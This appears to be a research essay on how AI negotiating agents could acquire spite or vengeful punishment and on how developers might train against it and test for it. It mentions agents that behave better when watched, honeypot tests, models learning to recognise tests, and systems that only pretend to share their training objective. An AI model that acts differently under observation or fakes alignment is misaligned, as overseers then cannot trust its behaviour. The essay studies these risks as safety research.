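The threat that sustains cooperation during training may be far harsher than necessary. Suppose two agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Under grim trigger, an agent responds to a defection by defecting in every remaining round. Under a milder policy, both agents defect for one round and then cooperate again. Either policy would deter a defection early in the match, because defecting gains 1 point immediately but loses at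 least 2 afterwards.

If both agents always cooperate in training, each scores 300 under either policy, so training doesn't favor the milder one. Now suppose that once the agents are in use, one defects by accident in the first round.

| What happens | The wronged agent scores | The other agent scores |
|---|---|---|
| No accident, either policy | 300 | 300 |
| Accident, milder punishment | 295 | 299 |
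| Accident, grim trigger | 99 | 103 |

The Center on Long-Term Risk uses grim trigger as a toy example of how training could leave excessive punishment in place. It also suggests that a harsh policy might become a taste for revenge, because an intrinsic wish to punish may be simpler, or easier for training to find, than a strategy of working out each time what punishment would achieve.

Accidents during training would reduce the problem. If one match in 1,000 began with such an accident, grim trigger would lower the wronged agent's average score by only about 0.2 points more than the milder policy, which might be too small a difference to affect training. If one match in ten did, the difference would be nearly 20 points. Models also choose actions partly at random while they learn, so training may test some punishments before the agents learn to cooperate. But an agent that learns to punish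 harshly while defections are common may continue to do so after defections stop.

Piche and colleagues sometimes train an agent against a stored earlier version of itself instead of its latest one. They do this to make agents more robust, but it could also help if the earlier versions are greedier, because those versions may keep provoking punishment and so reveal the losses it causes.

Grim trigger is an example of a more general worry, that a disposition which is harmless in training may do great harm elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a more extreme human example, the belief in several religions that sinners deserve eternal torment. Nobody could have predicted that belief just from knowing that people wish to deter wrongdoing. Bad generalisation is hard to rule out because it is similarly unpredictable and doesn't require any particular kind of training.

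### Agents chosen for their toughness

People may also select for punitive AI agents after training. Hammond and colleagues note that the choices of developers, consumers and regulators affect which models others use, copy or ban. A buyer who sees that punitive agents get better deals may want one, even if he doesn't care about revenge.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study the same choice among owners who hire human managers. In the earlier example of two firms, each earns 16 if both managers maximise profit. Suppose instead that only one owner also rewards his manager for sales, and that the rival manager knows this. The manager rewarded for sales makes 6 units, and the rival cuts his output from 4 units to 3. The first manager's firm then earns 18, and the rival's earns 9.

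If the rival doesn't know about the contract, it keeps making 4 units. The aggressive manager then makes 5.5 units, and his firm earns 13.75, less than if he had maximised profit. Fershtman and Judd note that each owner therefore wants other managers to know his manager's incentives, and that they would probably learn them through repeated dealings. They add that an owner could get the same effect by hiring someone already known to be aggressive.

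In their model, owners don't always want aggressive managers. When firms choose prices instead of quantities, each owner wants a manager who will keep prices high, because the rival will then raise prices too. Both firms gain at their customers' expense. The advantage of a distorted contract also disappears as the number of competing firms grows. People may therefore choose gentler AI agents in some markets and tougher ones in others.

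Refusing a bad offer is closer to revenge than producing too much is. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a small ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer 1 and keep 5, or offer 5 and keep 1. The responder can play in person or hire an agent. A compliant agent accepts any offer, while a tough agent's contract makes it refuse 1. In the table, hiring either agent lowers the responder's payoff by 0.5. The last column assumes that a proposer who can't see the contract expects the agent to be compliant.

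| Who plays for the responder | Responder earns if the contract is visible | Responder earns if it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The responder himself | 1 | 1 |
| A compliant agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A tough agent | 4.5 | −0.5 |

If the contract is hidden, the proposer makes the high offer only if he thinks the agent is more than 80% likely to be tough. Whatever he offers, a tough agent then earns the responder no more than a compliant one would. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that under certain conditions hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments, in the sense that they do not change which outcomes are Nash equilibria.

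Koçkesen and Ok show that a hidden contract may still work if the proposer can see that the responder has hired an agent. A responder who wanted to accept a low offer could have done so himself and saved the fee. The proposer may therefore conclude that anyone who pays for an agent has told the agent to reject low offers.

This inference is much weaker for AI agents, because people have other reasons to use them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that firms can use AI to bargain with suppliers they couldn't afford to deal with one by one. If nearly everyone bargains through an AI agent for convenience, using one isn't evidence of toughness. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the responder can't change the contract once bargaining has begun. An owner who can send his AI agent a new instruction after a low offer will be tempted to tell it to accept.

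*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues (2025), in which AI agents' negotiation outcomes still varied substantially with the people they represented. A vengeful person might therefore be able to make their agent somewhat vengeful, even if the developer had trained the underlying model to be forgiving.

### Changing what training rewards

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests selecting agents on their absolute scores instead of their scores relative to others. This removes the reason to give up 1 point so that a rival loses 3. But selection can still favor vengefulness as a way to make threats credible, because a visibly vengeful defender in the deterrence game also has a higher absolute score than a meek one.

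Developers could also reward an agent for benefiting others. If an agent is rewarded for its lead over one rival, adding more than two-thirds of the rival's score to the reward would mean that the harmful action lowers the agent's reward. But too much concern for others could make an agent easy to exploit. An agent rewarded for the two players' combined score would have no reason to defend its prize in the deterrence game, because the total is 4 whoever ends up with the prize.

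Developers could also filter the examples that a model imitates, removing demonstrations of pointless retaliation, or tell the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in a dispute. This seems practical for small sets of examples that developers choose themselves, but it is much less practical for the enormous body of writing from which a model first learns. A model that knew nothing about revenge would also be bad at predicting people. Filters would have to distinguish revenge from useful punishment, which is difficult when both look the same in a single example.

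The Center on Long-Term Risk also proposes removing training games that reward toughness. These include games with strategic substitutes, such as Chicken, and zero-sum games when other tasks could teach the same skills. The center makes an exception for safety methods that need opposed agents, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so a person can judge which is right.

Leaving out these games would conflict with what people want from a bargaining agent, because refusing to give way often works in real negotiations. Hammond and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues (2023), who found that language models bargained more aggressively after repeated play and self-criticism. A developer that avoided such practice might sell a weaker negotiator. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that developers need evidence its proposals would not make their systems much less competitive.

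Removing every tough opponent could also leave the grim-trigger problem unsolved, because harsh punishments would never be tested. Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating agents against varied partners, including hostile ones, and adding rare but dangerous situations to training. It might therefore be better to keep some games that provoke retaliation but penalise agents for doing more harm than necessary.

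These changes may not last if the system later develops goals its developers did not intend. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks reducing spite would matter most in this situation, because agents tend to protect their preferences, and even a misaligned system would be less dangerous without a wish to harm others. But the Center is not confident that developers could influence such a system's goals.

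If habits formed early in training become lasting goals, developers would have to intervene early and predict which habits would survive. If early habits don't matter and the outcome depends on the final training objective, a less competitive objective might help, unless training tends to produce systems that only pretend to share it. Without knowing which account is right, developers cannot tell whether to concentrate on the early stages or the final objective.

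### Testing for a wish to harm

Developers need to measure spite to see whether these changes work. One possible template is *neuralFOMO* (2025), which tests for envy by letting language models give up points to lower an opponent's score. In one example, Qwen-3-30B cooperated at first, then gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move. *neuralFOMO* treats this as envy, but it could equally be revenge or an attempt to discourage further aggression. To tell these motives apart, a tester would also need rounds in which the opponent is ahead but has done nothing aggressive, and rounds after which the two players will never meet again.

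A tester could also offer a choice of punishments. Suppose that when a challenger seizes the prize of 4 in the deterrence game, the defender can either take 5 from it and lose 1, or take 20 and lose 3. The challenger knows in advance that the defender will do one or the other. Both punishments exceed the prize, so they deter a rational challenger equally well, and an agent interested only in deterrence should choose the smaller one. If the agent understood the game and still repeatedly chose the larger one, that would be evidence of a wish to harm.

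Agents might behave better when they know someone is watching, so Hammond and colleagues suggest "honeypots", test situations that tempt an agent to misbehave while implying that nobody is monitoring it. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes searching for inputs that provoke conflict, penalising spiteful responses to them, and using tools that examine a model's reasoning to learn why it punished. Penalising every spiteful response found in testing could also teach a model to recognise tests, so developers should keep some tests out of training.

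### Would a less vengeful AI be exploited?

The main objection to these proposals is that less scrupulous rivals may offer worse deals to an AI that serves human interests, or threaten it more often, if they know it is forgiving. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes this objection seriously but still thinks reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm.

It predicts that rivals will respond only weakly to a change in an AI's spitefulness, partly because they may not know enough about how the AI was trained or what it wants. If challengers assume that every defender is meek, a defender is better off without a wish for revenge, because it no longer fights over a prize it would have lost anyway.

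This reply depends on preferences staying hidden. In the earlier calculation, where one challenger in ten can't be deterred, the change turns from a benefit into a loss once challengers can see the defender's preferences about 48 per cent of the time. Better methods for inspecting AI systems could therefore make the objection much stronger.

Even if an AI's preferences stay hidden, rivals may also discover that it is forgiving by practising against it or dealing with it repeatedly. Piche and colleagues judged GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, too cooperative and found that greedy agents could exploit it. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment resisted this sort of exploitation, which suggests that a forgiving AI needs some way to respond to greed, though not necessarily a desire for revenge.

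The Center on Long-Term Risk also argues that some rivals may have committed to a course of action before considering how spiteful the AI is. Verification can't change how these rivals behave. But a rival that expects to be able to inspect other agents has a reason to wait before committing, so that it can threaten the forgiving ones and avoid the vengeful ones.

Its other reply is that reducing spite would matter mainly where alignment has failed. In that case, the less spiteful AI wouldn't be serving human interests anyway, so people would lose little if a rival exploited it. Verification doesn't affect this argument directly, but the argument gives little reassurance to a developer whose AI does serve human interests and has had the same training.

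### Keeping deterrence without the wish to harm

The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI systems to punish wrongdoers in order to deter bad behaviour, not out of a desire to make them suffer. Hammond and colleagues also accept that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish defectors, but they call vengefulness a crude instrument for this and prefer punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary damage.

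An agent that punishes only when it expects some later benefit would still not punish in its last encounter. One solution is what the Center on Long-Term Risk calls an updateless punishment policy. The agent carries out whatever policy would have been best to adopt in advance, even if doing so no longer does any good. Such a policy, like a punitive rule, would deter as reliably as a taste for revenge, without giving the agent a reason to do excessive harm or reject a surrogate goal.

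The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that such policies may be hard to train, particularly where developers have little control over what a system learns. If training scores the defender only on what happens after a seizure, retaliating always looks like a mistake, so training removes the policy. Training would have to score the defender across all matches, including those where the threat kept challengers away.

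That only works if the challengers in training can detect the policy and respond to it, and those same conditions would favour a taste for revenge. The developer could not tell from the scores alone whether the agent had acquired the policy or the taste for revenge. Penalising harm beyond what deterrence needs would at least favour the policy over a more violent disposition.
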